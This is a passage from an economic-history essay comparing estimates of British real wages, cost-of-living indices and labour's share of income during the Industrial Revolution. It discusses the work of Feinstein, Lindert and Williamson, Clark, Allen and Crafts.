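| Version of the index | Fall in prices, 1810/14 to 1849/51 | Real-wage gain with unchanged money earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Lindert and Williamson's | 51.0% | 104% |
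| With Feinstein's budget weights | 47.8% | 92% |
| With potatoes, milk and cheese added | 43.7% | 78% |
| With oatmeal, drink, and new clothing and rent series | 37.4% | 60% |

Feinstein's budget weights took 3.2 points off because, on balance, they shifted spending away from the goods that had become cheapest.

Adding potatoes, milk and cheese reduced the measured fall in prices by another 4.1 points, to 43.7 per cent. The starting years of 1810 to 1814 included some of the highest grain prices of the war, so bread prices fell a long way afterwards. An index that represents food mainly by bread and other goods with large price falls will exaggerate how much cheaper a family's meals became. If the three added foods took 15 per cent of spending, for example, a fall of about 20 per cent in their prices, compared with 48 per cent for the rest of the basket, would produce the average of 43.7.

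This step is hard to dispute in principle, because poor families ate potatoes and cheese, and leaving them out of an index means assuming that their prices moved like those of the foods it includes. Historians could still disagree about the prices, since a labourer might grow his own potatoes or buy milk from a neighbour who kept no accounts.

Oatmeal, drink and the new series for clothing and rent together removed the last 6.3 points. Oatmeal mattered because many northern families ate it where southerners ate wheat bread, and Silberling's budget had looked odd without beer. For clothing, Feinstein dealt with the problem Crafts had raised. Workers bought shirts, coats and boots, and paid for wool, leather and sewing as well as cotton. Machines had made cotton yarn and cloth much cheaper, but tailors and shoemakers still worked by hand, so finished clothes had less room to fall in price than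 cloth.

Including rent makes the fall in the cost of living smaller if rents held up while food became cheaper, as one would expect in crowded, growing towns. But Lindert and Williamson had already included the Trentham rents, so the new series reduces the fall further only if its rents fell less, or rose more, than those. If they rose less, the new series makes the fall larger, and clothing and the other additions have to outweigh this effect for the overall fall to be smaller.

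The size of each step also depends on the order in which the changes are made. Adding potatoes to an index that already uses Feinstein's weights has a different effect from adding them to the original index. The total is 13.6 points in any order, but the share due to any one change is only approximate.

Prices also account for most of the difference in real wages. The revised optimistic estimate was a gain of about 75 per cent since 1810, while the midpoint of Feinstein's range for 1810 to 1850 is a little over 31 per cent. Real wages at the end of the period were therefore about 33 per cent higher, relative to 1810, on the optimistic estimate than on Feinstein's. The two price indices alone would make them about 28 per cent higher. Pay and small differences in coverage and dates explain the rest.

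### A gain of about a third in seventy years

Feinstein's index of real earnings rose from an average of 100 in 1778/82 to 137 in 1848/52, or about 0.45 per cent a year. Over almost the same seventy years, Lindert and Williamson's original index for blue-collar men rose by 99 per cent.

Money earnings roughly kept up with prices from the 1780s to 1815, so real earnings barely changed. They rose slowly after 1815, but by 1855 they were only about 30 per cent above their level in the early 1780s, because higher prices during the Crimean War had reversed some of the earlier gain. Feinstein dated substantial and lasting improvement from the late 1850s. In his summary, quoted by Koot, most workers endured "almost a century of hard toil with little or no advance", though he did not think they had become poorer.

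He explained this mainly by the supply of labour. The population was growing quickly and Irish migrants added to the number of people looking for work, so employers could hire without raising real wages much. The labour market began to tighten in the mid-1850s and 1860s, and falling prices after 1873 raised real earnings further. This explanation fits the timing, but the wage series cannot separate the effects of population from those of machinery because both were changing at once.

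The figure of 137 is for workers in full employment. Feinstein estimated that unemployment averaged about 5 per cent from 1770 to 1815 and about 8 per cent from then until the 1850s. The share of possible working time that an average worker was employed therefore fell from about 95 to 92 per cent, which lowers the figure by about 3 per cent. After allowing for unemployment and short-time working, he put the gain between 1778/82 and 1853/57 at less than 30 per cent.

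Feinstein then adjusted for the number of people each wage had to support. Families were having more children, and the number of dependants per worker rose from 2.61 in 1771 to 3.06 in 1821, where it stayed until the 1860s. A wage that had supported 3.61 people, counting the worker, now had to support 4.06, so each person's share was about 11 per cent smaller. He deducted about 10 per cent for this. He used estimates by Williamson and others of between 3 and 8 per cent for the worse conditions of town life. He deducted another 2 per cent because relief payments to the poor fell by about 40 per cent after Parliament reformed the Poor Law in 1834.

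Together, these adjustments cut the gain in the average working-class family's standard of living from about 30 per cent to between 10 and 15 per cent. Feinstein also noted that sellers were adulterating more of the food and drink that workers bought, but he did not estimate the effect. His figures also leave out state services and the benefit of new kinds of goods, which would raise the gain.

The final range treats the deductions as percentage points, subtracting 10, 2 and between 3 and 8 from 30. If each deduction is a percentage of the later income, they should be compounded instead, which leaves a gain of only about 6 to 11 per cent. Lindert and Williamson's adjusted gain has the same problem, and compounding their deductions reduces it from 86 to about 74 per cent. Compounding lowers both estimates but leaves them almost as far apart as before.

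Feinstein also calculated an average for the whole United Kingdom, which then included Ireland. Lindert and Williamson had left Ireland out. Real earnings, adjusted for unemployment, rose by 21 per cent in Great Britain between 1778/82 and the mid-1830s, but by only 13 per cent in the United Kingdom. From the mid-1830s to 1878/82, they rose faster in the United Kingdom, by 62 per cent compared with 43 per cent in Great Britain.

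Part of the reversal comes from a change in which workers were counted. Irish workers were much poorer than British ones, and a great many of them died in the famine of the late 1840s or emigrated afterwards. The United Kingdom's average would therefore have risen even if no surviving worker had received a pay rise. An index that includes Ireland gives a fuller picture of the country's workers before the famine, but its rise afterwards is partly due to these deaths and emigration.

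### What Feinstein's error range leaves out

Feinstein was unusually open about how wrong he might be, grading the reliability of his estimates and attaching margins of error to the grades. He based the margins on his own judgement of the sources and could not calculate them as he would for a random sample. They put the real-earnings index for 1848/52 between 119 and 155, or about 13 per cent either side of 137. That range runs from a gain of 19 per cent in seventy years, which would have been hard for a family to notice, to one of 55 per cent, which would have been obvious to anyone who remembered the 1780s.

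For 1810 to 1850 Feinstein gave a narrower range, a gain of between 24 and 39 per cent. The optimists' 75 per cent is almost twice the upper limit. A range that covered everything informed historians disagreed about should have come closer to including an estimate by two leading specialists. Feinstein's margins allowed for mistakes in his wages and prices, but not for the possibility that another historian would be right to choose different goods, budgets or rents.

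Lindert and Williamson varied the budgets, clothing prices and rents across sixteen price indices but took their pay data as given, so their range of results reflects uncertainty about the cost of living and not about pay. Their lowest result for blue-collar workers between 1781 and 1851 was a gain of 62 per cent, above Feinstein's upper limit of 55 per cent for nearly the same years. Feinstein also included women and Scotland, but that difference is too small to explain why the ranges do not overlap.

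## The dispute between Clark and Allen over prices, 2001 to 2010

Three years after Feinstein's article, Gregory Clark began publishing new wage and price series for England, using manuscript accounts that had become available since Bowley's time. He published farm wages in 2001, builders' wages in 2005, a much longer run of farm wages in 2007 and a national series in 2010. Robert Allen replied in 2007 with a price index that combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's, and his resulting real-wage estimates were nearly as pessimistic as Feinstein's.

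Clark's *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2017* (2018) gives his figures by decade. The table shows them on a common base, with the 1780s at 100.

| Decade | Money earnings | Cost of living | Real earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1790s | 118 | 115 | 103 |
| 1800s | 156 | 154 | 101 |
| 1810s | 192 | 175 | 110 |
| 1820s | 180 | 146 | 123 |
| 1830s | 185 | 136 | 137 |
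| 1840s | 194 | 130 | 149 |
| 1850s | 205 | 125 | 163 |

In Feinstein's series, real earnings had barely changed by 1815 and had risen only about 30 per cent by 1855. Clark's series passed that mark about twenty years earlier. As in Lindert and Williamson's series, the post-war gain in Clark's comes almost entirely from falling prices, since money earnings were only 1 per cent higher in the 1840s than in the 1810s.

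### Wages from farms and building sites

Clark, in *Farm Wages and Living Standards in the Industrial Revolution* (2001), accepted Bowley's farm wage figures for the years after 1824 but not the earlier ones, because they relied so heavily on interpolation. Feinstein had used Bowley's series despite his doubts, and called the missing benchmark between 1795 and 1824 its "most worrying feature". Clark's series differs from Bowley's most during the French wars.

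Clark's figure is the average day wage outside harvest. To allow for harvest pay, he added 61 per cent for six weeks of the year and 32 per cent for two weeks of haymaking, which raises the average over a fifty-week year by 8.6 per cent. *The long march of history* (Clark 2007) extended the farm series back to 1209. The builders' wages come from *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark 2005) and cover nearly eight centuries.

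To get a national wage for men, Clark combined these series with the pay of coal miners:

average day wage = 1.207 × b × farm wage + c × coal wage + 0.575 × (1 − b − c) × (craftsman's wage + building labourer's wage)

Here b is the share of men in farming and fishing, and c is the share in coal mining. The 1.207 allows for harvest pay and for the higher incomes of farmers and bailiffs. A coefficient of 0.5 would give a simple average of the two building wages. Clark used 0.575 because the statistician Leone Levi's estimate of pay in 1866 implied that men outside farming and mining earned more than the average builder. The formula gives 19.1d. a day for the 1780s and 37.0d. for the 1840s.

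By the 1840s about 71 per cent of men worked outside farming and mining. The formula assumes that pay for all of them, including spinners, weavers and clerks, rose and fell with builders' wages. The resulting series still tracks Feinstein's after 1820, even though the assumption seems rash.

The average also rises when men leave farming for better-paid work. The share of men in farming fell from 48 per cent in the 1780s to 26 per cent in the 1840s. If we apply 1840s wages to the 1780s mix of occupations, the average is 33.7d. instead of 37.0d., and the gain in real earnings falls from 49 to about 35 per cent. Feinstein's index also includes the gains from such moves, so they do not explain why Clark's rises faster.

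The farming share for the 1780s is uncertain. Clark had wills for the 1650s and parish registers for 1813 to 1820, in which 28 per cent of men appear only as "labourer". For the years between, he used a formula in which richer countries have a smaller farming share. The farming share then depends partly on national income, which depends on the farming share, so Clark recalculated both until they stopped changing. An error in either could carry over into the other.

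Clark's money earnings rise 9 per cent more than Feinstein's between the 1770s and the 1860s, and most of that difference must have arisen before 1820. In Crafts's comparison, which covers 1780 to 1840, Clark's real wage ends about 31 per cent higher than Feinstein's when the two series are set equal in 1780. Differences in money earnings therefore account for roughly a third of the gap in real wages, and differences in prices account for most of the rest.

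### How Clark priced the cost of living

Prices in old accounts vary with the buyer as well as the year. In London in 1827 the Clothworkers' guild paid 20d. a gallon for milk, the Bethlem asylum 13d. and the King's household 24d. A series that switched from one buyer's accounts to another's would show a price change that never happened. Clark used regressions to separate the effect of the year from the effects of place, purchaser, quality and unit of measurement. This is a clear improvement on splicing accounts by hand, although many of the buyers were still institutions of the kind Ashton had distrusted.

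Clark combined the prices in a geometric index, which multiplies price changes together instead of adding them:

price index = Π (new price ÷ old price)^(share of spending)

The poor family in the invented bread-and-cloth economy spent 80 per cent of its budget on bread, and its fixed-weight index was 106. Its geometric index is 100 × 1.2^0.8 × 0.5^0.2, or about 100.7, so a 10 per cent rise in money earnings becomes a real gain of 9 per cent instead of 4. The geometric formula assumes that the family keeps spending the same share of its money on each good, and so buys twice as much cloth when the price of cloth halves.

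The geometric formula assumes that families keep spending the same share of their budget on a good when its price changes, which is plausible for cloth but absurd for salt. Clark's salt price fell by 91 per cent between the 1810s and the 1840s. Salt makes up only about half of 1 per cent of spending in his index, but under the geometric formula its fall in price lowers the whole cost of living by about 1.2 per cent, as if families had started buying eleven times as much salt. A fixed-weight index with the same share would fall by less than half of 1 per cent.

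Some of Clark's other unusual choices reduce the real-wage gains he estimates. He estimated rents for housing of constant quality from 5,125 observations over several centuries, a much broader base than Lindert and Williamson's rents from Trentham. Rents rose a great deal relative to other prices as towns grew, and Clark raised their weight from 5 per cent of spending before 1820 to 11 per cent afterwards. He also gave services, including domestic servants, a weight of about a tenth. The price of a servant is mostly a wage, so it tends to rise with wages.

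Clothing, the weak point of Lindert and Williamson's index, cannot explain much of Clark's optimism either. In Clark's index after 1820, cotton cloth makes up 7 per cent of the clothing budget, or less than 1 per cent of total spending, and complete suits make up nearly half of the clothing budget.

Clark took his prices for furniture, pottery, brooms and other household goods mainly from the records of London's Foundling Hospital from 1759 to 1856. He assumed that these goods made up 3 or 4 per cent of spending. The average insured house of 1801 to 1850 was worth £449 and its contents £242, which suggests that this share may be too low for property owners. However, few labourers can have owned such houses.

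### Allen's combined index and the price of bread

Allen's *Pessimism preserved* (2007) examined the sources for Clark's and Feinstein's spending weights and price series. Allen judged some of Clark's innovations to be improvements but thought many had made the index worse. He built a new index from the best components of both, and the index and the real-wage growth it implied were much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's. Real wages rise by 14 per cent between 1770 and 1830 in Allen's *Engels' pause*, compared with 42 per cent between the 1770s and the 1830s in Clark's series.

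Clark and Allen disagreed about the price of bread. Most surviving bread prices from before 1816 are for London, where a regulation called the assize of bread set them. The assize fixed how much flour a baker should get from a bushel of wheat, how many loaves from the flour, and how much he could charge for baking. Clark distrusted these prices and calculated his own from the cost of wheat, labour, fuel, salt and candles.

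Clark inferred that the quality of London bread had changed, because its price did not keep pace with costs. Around 1790 bread sold for about 8 per cent less than his estimate of what it cost to make, and bakers could hardly have sold at a loss for years. After the assize ended in 1815, the price quickly rose by nearly 10 per cent relative to cost. The assize was based on 390 pounds of wheat yielding 240 pounds of flour, with the rest lost as bran. A miller who left more bran in the flour could get more loaves from the same wheat, and the price of a loaf would then understate the price of good bread.

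Allen objected that Clark had exaggerated wheat's share of the cost of bread. Clark had relied on the navy's baking costs for 1767, of which wheat made up 92 per cent. By Clark's account, Allen (2008), in *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms*, pointed out that these costs left out the baker's return for his capital and for managing the business. Clark replied with figures from the London assize for 1797 to 1813, in which wheat made up 81 per cent of the price of bread and profit 10 per cent. Even after he allowed for that profit, bread was too cheap around 1790.

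Clark's reply deals with the size of the wheat share, but he still has to assume that bakers always earned the same 10 per cent. If the end of regulation let them charge more for the same loaf, a cost-of-living index should include the increase, because customers paid it.

A higher bread price would have only a small effect on Clark's own index. Bread makes up about 22 per cent of spending in the index during the French wars and 15 per cent after 1820, so making bread 10 per cent dearer after 1815 would raise the cost of living by about 2 per cent. For a labourer's family that spent half its income on bread, the same change would add about 5 per cent. Bread alone therefore cannot explain the gap between Clark and Feinstein, and how much of the gap it explains depends on whose spending the index is meant to represent.

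### Whose budget to price

More records could narrow the disagreement about bread. Millers' accounts would show how much flour they got from a bushel of wheat, and bakers' accounts would show their profits. Farm accounts have already improved the evidence on wartime wages, and historians could test Clark's housing figures against new rent records. They would still have to choose which family's spending to use, because no archive can settle that.

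Clark's index is for all wage earners, including the middle classes, so he used the whole economy's spending pattern. His earnings series also includes the self-employed and salaried workers, so his pay and prices cover roughly the same people. Feinstein's index is for manual workers. Either choice is defensible, depending on the question, but Engels and his successors were asking about manual workers.

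Clark knew that the choice of whose budget to price mattered. Earlier studies had priced the budgets of labourers and craftsmen, so in *Lifestyles of the Rich and Famous* (2004) he set out to measure the cost of living for people who consumed as modern Europeans do. His prices also show how much the living costs of two households could diverge.

| Item | Change in Clark's price, 1780s to 1840s |
|---|---|
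| Potatoes | up 75% |
| Milk, butter and cheese | up 58% |
| Beer | up 57% |
| Meat | up 40% |
| Bread | up 22% |
| Tea | down 42% |
| Coffee | down 61% |
| Whole cost of living | up 30% |

Suppose a farm labourer's family spent half its food money on bread and a sixth each on potatoes, dairy produce and beer. By Clark's prices and his geometric formula, this diet cost about 41 per cent more in the 1840s than in the 1780s. Farm day wages rose by 61 per cent, so a day's pay bought about 14 per cent more of this food. Clark's full price index gives a real gain of 24 per cent for the same wages. The budget is invented and the 1840s include the potato blight, but the wages and prices come from Clark, the leading optimist.

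If bread prices rose by a further 10 per cent relative to cost and stayed there, bread went up by about a third over the period, slightly more than the whole index. Giving bread a larger weight therefore slightly increases the rise in the cost of living if the shop price is used, but reduces it if Clark's calculated price is used.

Gas lighting raises a different problem, because workers used it without buying it. By the 1850s gas gave the same light as candles for about a sixth of the cost, but before 1870 perhaps only middle- and upper-class homes had it. Clark gave it some weight anyway, because the poor also benefited from gaslit streets, pubs and shops, and London alone had 54,000 gas street lamps by 1876. That is a reasonable argument about welfare, but public lighting did not lower the price a labourer paid to light his own home. Gas never accounts for more than 1 per cent of spending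 in the index, so even its steep fall in price lowers the index by little more than 1 per cent.

### Why the wages mattered to Clark

Clark used his series of day wages as the main evidence for a theory about a much longer period than the Industrial Revolution. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) he argued that every society before 1800 was Malthusian (after the economist Thomas Malthus), meaning that better technology raised incomes only until population growth brought income per person back down. In his 2018 figures, average real earnings at 2010 prices were £2,789 a year in the 1440s and £1,753 in the first decade of the nineteenth century. They did not pass the level of the 1440s until the 1850s.

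In his 2005 paper, Clark also compared wages with population and dated the break from technological stagnation to around 1640, long before the mills. In a Malthusian economy with unchanging technology, wages should fall as the population grows, so if they hold up, people must have found ways to produce more.

In Clark's account, unskilled workers received a large share of the gains after 1800. Building craftsmen earned about 1.5 times as much as their labourers in both the 1780s and the 1860s, so the labourers' pay kept pace with the craftsmen's. Clark argued that this counted against theories in which industrialization began because skills became more valuable. Farm labourers' real day wage, however, rose by only 24 per cent on his index between the 1780s and the 1840s, about half as much as that of building labourers.

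Many economic historians think that English incomes grew substantially between 1200 and 1800. To reconcile this with high medieval day wages, some propose that medieval labourers worked only 100 to 150 days a year. Clark and McComb (2021), in *Before the Dawn*, tested this idea using the pay of workers whose employers sometimes fed them. If a carpenter got 4d. a day without food and 2½d. with it, his food cost 1½d., or 38 per cent of the full wage. A man who worked 100 days a year had to feed himself for more than three and a half days on each day's pay, so his daily food could cost at most 27 per cent of that pay.

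In 91 observations from 1450 to 1499, food made up 41 per cent of the wage, almost the same as the 40 per cent in 1834, when men worked at least 300 days a year. This is good evidence against a 100-day year, unless men ate much worse at home on idle days than they did at an employer's table.

Clark, Cummins and Smith used a different kind of evidence in *Malthus, wages, and preindustrial growth* (2012). From occupations in wills and probate records, they estimated that only 60 per cent of people worked in farming in the later sixteenth century and in the 1650s. Such a small share suggests that the country was fairly rich, because poor countries need most of their workers to grow food.

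### Why they mattered to Allen

Allen also thought that English workers were well paid by world standards, but he drew a different conclusion. He argued that Britain invented machines because its labour was unusually expensive and its coal unusually cheap. A spinning machine that saved labour could pay for itself in Lancashire but lose money where spinners earned much less.

Allen (2013), in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, compared countries by dividing a labourer's yearly earnings by the cost of keeping a family at subsistence. Between 1700 and 1760, a building labourer earned about three times subsistence in London, twice subsistence elsewhere in southern England, and one and a half times subsistence in the north. A building labourer in northern Italy earned just enough for subsistence.

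Subsistence here means a diet of the cheapest grain and very little else. Allen contrasted this with the diet of a gardener in Ealing, west of London, whose budget Frederick Eden had recorded. The gardener complained of high prices, but he bought white bread, beef, cheese and beer. If his family had got the same calories from oatmeal, it would have saved £17 17s. 3d., about half its yearly income. Allen recalled that he had once used this budget in his teaching as an example of poverty. When an Indian economist told him that the family was rich, he dismissed the remark, but he later came to agree.

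The historian Jane Humphries objected that Allen's diets contained too few calories, and he agreed. He had allowed 1,940 calories a day for a man and counted a family's needs as those of three men, but he now allowed 2,100 calories for each of four people. The change raised the cost of subsistence and so lowered the estimated living standard in every country, but it left Britain's lead almost unchanged.

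Humphries also proposed nearly the opposite explanation of the factories, that employers built them to use the cheap labour of women and children. Allen replied with Arthur Young's figures from the 1780s, which imply that an English woman who spun all day earned about a third more in real terms than a French one. This answers the claim that English women were cheap by European standards. But they could still have been cheap compared with English men, which would have mattered to a mill owner choosing whom to hire.

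Allen's theory of invention and his pessimism about real wages are separate claims. The theory requires that British wages were high before the machines arrived, and a price index for later decades cannot show whether they were. Allen's index does not undermine Clark's Malthusian theory either, because that theory rests on the centuries before 1800. A reader could consistently accept Clark's estimates of medieval wages, Allen's explanation of why the spinning machine was invented, and Feinstein's finding that real wages rose slowly.

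Allen's own figures show that gains were not slow in every region. Between 1760 and 1820, building labourers' earnings fell from about three times subsistence to two and a half in London, and rose from one and a half to two and a half in the north. By 1850 labourers in every region earned at least three times subsistence. Over the ninety years, northern building labourers' real pay had therefore roughly doubled, while that of London's had gained little or nothing.

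## Whether labour's share of income fell, 2009 to 2022

Allen and Clark had argued over how much a worker's pay would buy. In 2009 Allen asked who had received the rest of what workers produced. *Engels' pause* reports that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent. Allen argued that the early gains had gone mainly to owners of capital, who saved part of them and so financed the investment that eventually raised wages.

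The economist Carl Benedikt Frey repeated the first pair of figures in a 2019 book about automation. In 2020 Crafts corrected both figures and recalculated the shares of national income. He concluded that profits had grown at landlords' expense, and that labour's share was much the same in 1860 as in 1770. He reached the same conclusions in the 2022 journal version.

### Profit as a remainder

To estimate labour's income, Allen multiplied average real earnings by the number of people in work. He took Feinstein's money earnings for manual workers, divided them by his own cost-of-living index, and added 14 per cent to allow for better-paid clerks, professionals and self-employed people. To estimate landlords' income, he multiplied rent per acre by the number of cultivated acres. He counted the rest of GDP as profit.

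Profit is calculated as the remainder, so it includes any error in the other figures. If workers received 58 per cent of national income but the calculation puts their share at 50, the missing eight points are counted as profit. As well as the returns on cotton mills, the remainder included income from housing, the earnings of railways after about 1840, and whatever a shopkeeper or small manufacturer made beyond the salary he could have earned as an employee.

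By this method, labour's share fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 49.0 per cent in 1840 and 44.4 per cent in 1860. Capital's share rose from 25.9 per cent in 1800 to 47.1 per cent in 1860. Allen put the profit rate, the yearly return on the capital stock, at nearly 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century and over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.

Business records gave Allen some support. Cotton firms earned between 9 and 13 per cent on their capital around 1800, and wool and worsted firms earned between 12 and 16 per cent in the 1850s. About half of the wool firms' capital was trade credit, so Allen reasoned that their buildings and machines must have earned more than 20 per cent. That follows only if trade credit earned much less than the buildings and machines. The recorded returns show a modest rise, and the two ranges overlap.

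His growth rates show when wages fell behind.

| Period | Output per worker, % a year | Real wage, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Wages grew faster than output before 1800, so on these figures the pause itself lasted from about 1800 to 1840.

Changes in relative prices could distort shares calculated in this way, so Allen checked his result by calculating labour's share in current money, which needs no price index. He used Feinstein's estimates of earnings and a revised version of the national income estimates that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had made in the 1960s. On this measure, labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841, a smaller drop than in his main series.

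### Scarce capital and the two phases

Some historians had blamed slow wage growth on bad luck: the French wars, poor harvests, and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain and kept food expensive until 1846. Others used Arthur Lewis's 1954 model, in which surplus labour from the countryside lets factories expand without raising pay. Allen thought Britain had too few farm workers for this. Agriculture employed 36 per cent of Britain's workforce in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in the countries Lewis had in mind, and British wages were well above subsistence.

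Allen started instead from Robert Solow's growth model of 1956, in which output depends on labour, capital and technology, and the country saves a fixed fraction of its income. He added land, and he made saving depend on who received the income, because surviving household budgets suggested that workers on average saved nothing. From Feinstein's investment figures *Engels’ pause* derives the equation

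investment ÷ GDP = 0.196 × capital's share + 0.138 × land's share

Capitalists saved about a fifth of their income and landlords about a seventh. The equation gives investment of 7.6 per cent of GDP with Allen's shares for 1800 and 9.3 per cent with his shares for 1840. Each year's investment adds to the capital stock, from which Allen deducted 2.4 per cent a year for wear.

Allen also needed to know how easily employers could replace labour with capital, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 1, employers use about 10 per cent more capital per worker when labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital. Allen's figure for 1810 was about 0.2, which implies an increase of only about 2 per cent. Many trades had just one kind of tool to choose from. Weavers in the 1760s, for example, used similar looms in England and India, although English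 wages were far higher. Each new job in a growing town also required roughly the same amount of housing, paving and drainage.

In the model, better technology works as if it multiplied the number of workers. Allen estimated that this effect grew by 0.4 per cent a year before 1801 and by 1.3 per cent a year over the next three decades. The capital stock did not keep pace, so there was less capital for each effective worker and its owners could charge more for it. If the elasticity is 0.2 and land is left aside, a 1 per cent fall in capital per effective worker raises the return on capital by about 5 per cent relative to the price of effective labour, and capital's total income by about 4 per cent relative to labour's.

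Capitalists saved part of their extra income, so investment grew. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity. Allen remarked that Marx had been right about the shift from wages to profits but wrong to expect it to continue.

Allen then ran the model with parts of the history removed. When he kept technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he kept technical progress fast but removed population growth, wages rose almost in step with output, because savings no longer had to go towards equipping a growing workforce. He did not blame population growth alone for the lag in wages, since the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly.

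The model reproduces the timing of the pause well. Allen regarded this as independent evidence for the pause, because he had fitted the model to the division of income in only two years, 1770 and 1860. That is fair for the timing, but he had supplied the fall in labour's share himself, by setting the share at 68 per cent in 1770 and 58 per cent in 1860. The low elasticity follows from that change. The 58 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the 44.4 per cent in his historical series for the same date.

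Allen found that the model worked almost as well with Clark's wages, which showed a milder pause. His explanation is therefore less dependent on one wage series, but the good fit cannot help anyone choose between the series.

### Correcting the headline pair

Crafts, who had helped to produce the output figures behind Allen's 46 per cent, followed Allen's method and got 39 per cent. New GDP estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015 gave 38.4 per cent. The 12 per cent for real wages was correct for Feinstein's original index, but Allen had used his own cost-of-living index in the rest of the paper, which gives 18 per cent. With Crafts's five-year averages, Allen's series rises 21 per cent.

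Output per worker therefore grew about twice as fast as real wages between 1780 and 1840, rather than nearly four times as fast. As the bread-and-cloth example showed, the division of income depends on the product wage, which is money earnings divided by the GDP deflator, so the remaining gap, though considerable, does not establish even a weaker form of Allen's conclusion. The new GDP estimates included a yearly deflator, which Allen did not have in 2009. Using it, Crafts found that the product wage rose by 44 per cent between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker.

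To turn these growth figures into shares, he needed one year in which the share was known. He took Allen's 55.8 per cent for 1800 and applied

share in year t = 55.8 × (product wage in t ÷ product wage in 1800) ÷ (output per worker in t ÷ output per worker in 1800)

With 1770 set at 100, the product wage was 104.2 in 1800 and 139.8 in 1840, and output per worker was 113.8 and 143.9. For 1840 the formula gives

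55.8 × (139.8 ÷ 104.2) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 59.2 per cent

The consumption wage, calculated from the same money earnings, was 109.3 in 1800 and 127.1 in 1840. If we put it into the formula instead, we get

55.8 × (127.1 ÷ 109.3) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 51.3 per cent

Labour's share rises by 3.4 points in the first calculation and falls by 4.5 points in the second. Workers' pay is the same in both, and the whole difference comes from the cost of living, which rose by about 15 per cent relative to the GDP deflator between 1800 and 1840.

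Cheap cotton exports had lowered the deflator, but labourers spent most of their money on food, which came largely from farms that the new technology had barely touched. If the price of cloth halved, a mill owner had to sell twice as much of it to pay a spinner the same weekly wage, but the spinner could buy little more bread or potatoes with that wage. Labour could therefore become more expensive for employers without workers living much better.

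Some of the benefit that workers missed went to customers abroad, who bought British cloth at falling prices, so employers did not get all of it.

Allen's calculation still measures something. Federico, Nuvolari and Vasta (2021), in *Inequality in Pre-Industrial Europe (1260–1850)*, distinguish a nominal labour share, which is the fraction of income paid to workers, from a real one, which is the fraction of the country's purchasing power that workers commanded. The two are connected by relative prices:

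nominal share = real share × (cost of living ÷ GDP deflator)

When food prices rise relative to other prices, labour's real share falls even if employers pay out the same proportion of income as before. The real share is a reasonable measure for studying inequality of living standards, but it cannot show that capitalists' share of national income rose, which was Allen's claim and the starting point of his model.

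### The disagreement that the deflator does not explain

Choosing the right deflator accounts for most of the difference between Allen's and Crafts's estimates of labour's share in 1840, which are 49.0 and 59.2 per cent, but less of the difference in 1860. Even with the consumption wage, Crafts's index numbers give a share of 54.8 per cent in 1860, only a point below the 1800 level and ten points above Allen's 44.4.

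The rest comes from the growth estimates. Allen's rates imply that output per worker rose by 69 per cent between 1800 and 1860 and real wages by 29 per cent. In Crafts's tables, output per worker rose by 44 per cent and real wages by 42 per cent. On the newer figures, output per worker grew by 0.31 per cent a year from 1800 to 1830, half of Allen's rate, so the pause had already shrunk considerably before the deflator was changed.

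Allen had also cited a direct estimate for the 1850s in an appendix. R. C. O. Matthews and colleagues had put wages at 43.5 per cent of national income in 1856, salaries at 6.9 per cent and the labour income of the self-employed at 7.4 per cent, or 57.8 per cent in total. Allen's figure of 44.4 per cent for 1860 was supposed to cover all three groups, yet it is barely higher than the figure for wages alone. This seems to me the clearest sign that his series had become too low by the end of the period, and it does not depend on the choice of price index.

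Crafts did not discuss Allen's check in current money, and his point about deflators does not answer it. The check used no cost-of-living index, and labour's share still fell from 50 to 45 per cent between 1801 and 1841. In Crafts's calculation the share rose from 55.8 to 59.2 per cent. Both men took money earnings from Feinstein, so they must disagree mainly about how fast the money value of national income grew. To produce both results, income per worker has to grow about 18 per cent more in Allen's version than in Crafts's.

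Both estimates of national income are uncertain. Deane and Cole estimated property income from tax returns, so their total for 1801, £232 million, depends on their allowance for tax evasion. Clark thought evasion was worse than they allowed and that income in 1801 was much higher. A higher income in 1801 means a lower starting share for labour, and so a smaller fall afterwards. Allen objected that Clark's evidence came from new leases of charity property. Rents were rising quickly during the wars, so new tenants paid more than the average tenant. Allen also pointed to three estimates from the period, of £204 million, £241 million and £243 million, which fall on either side of Deane and Cole's.

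The newer figures have a different weakness. According to Federico and colleagues, Broadberry's team estimated output at constant prices and then used a price index to convert it into current money. Crafts's result therefore depends on the accuracy of that index. An error of 10 per cent in the index's fall between 1800 and 1840 would move his estimate for 1840 by about six points, enough to turn the rise into a fall.

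### Other estimates of labour's share

Crafts set his results beside several earlier ones, including those that Clark published in 2010. Clark had added up wages, rents and profits directly.

| Year | Allen, 2009 | Crafts, 2020 | Clark, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 60.9% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| 1850 | 47.4% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
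| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Clark's estimates of labour's share rise the most, as expected from his more optimistic wage series. Crafts noted that his own estimates would have been higher if he had used Clark's pay data. He used the pessimists' earnings data instead and still found no fall after 1800.

Labour's share in Crafts's series jumps by six points in the 1840s and drops by five in the 1850s, which is more likely to reflect errors in the wage and price data than two large transfers of income in twenty years. Crafts printed 60.2 per cent for 1860, the last figure in the series, but his formula and index numbers give 62.1. Neither figure would support the decline in labour's share that Allen reported.

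The most useful comparison comes from Allen's own 2019 study of social tables. These were contemporaries' lists of the classes in society, with the number of families in each and their average income. Crafts reports Allen's results as follows.

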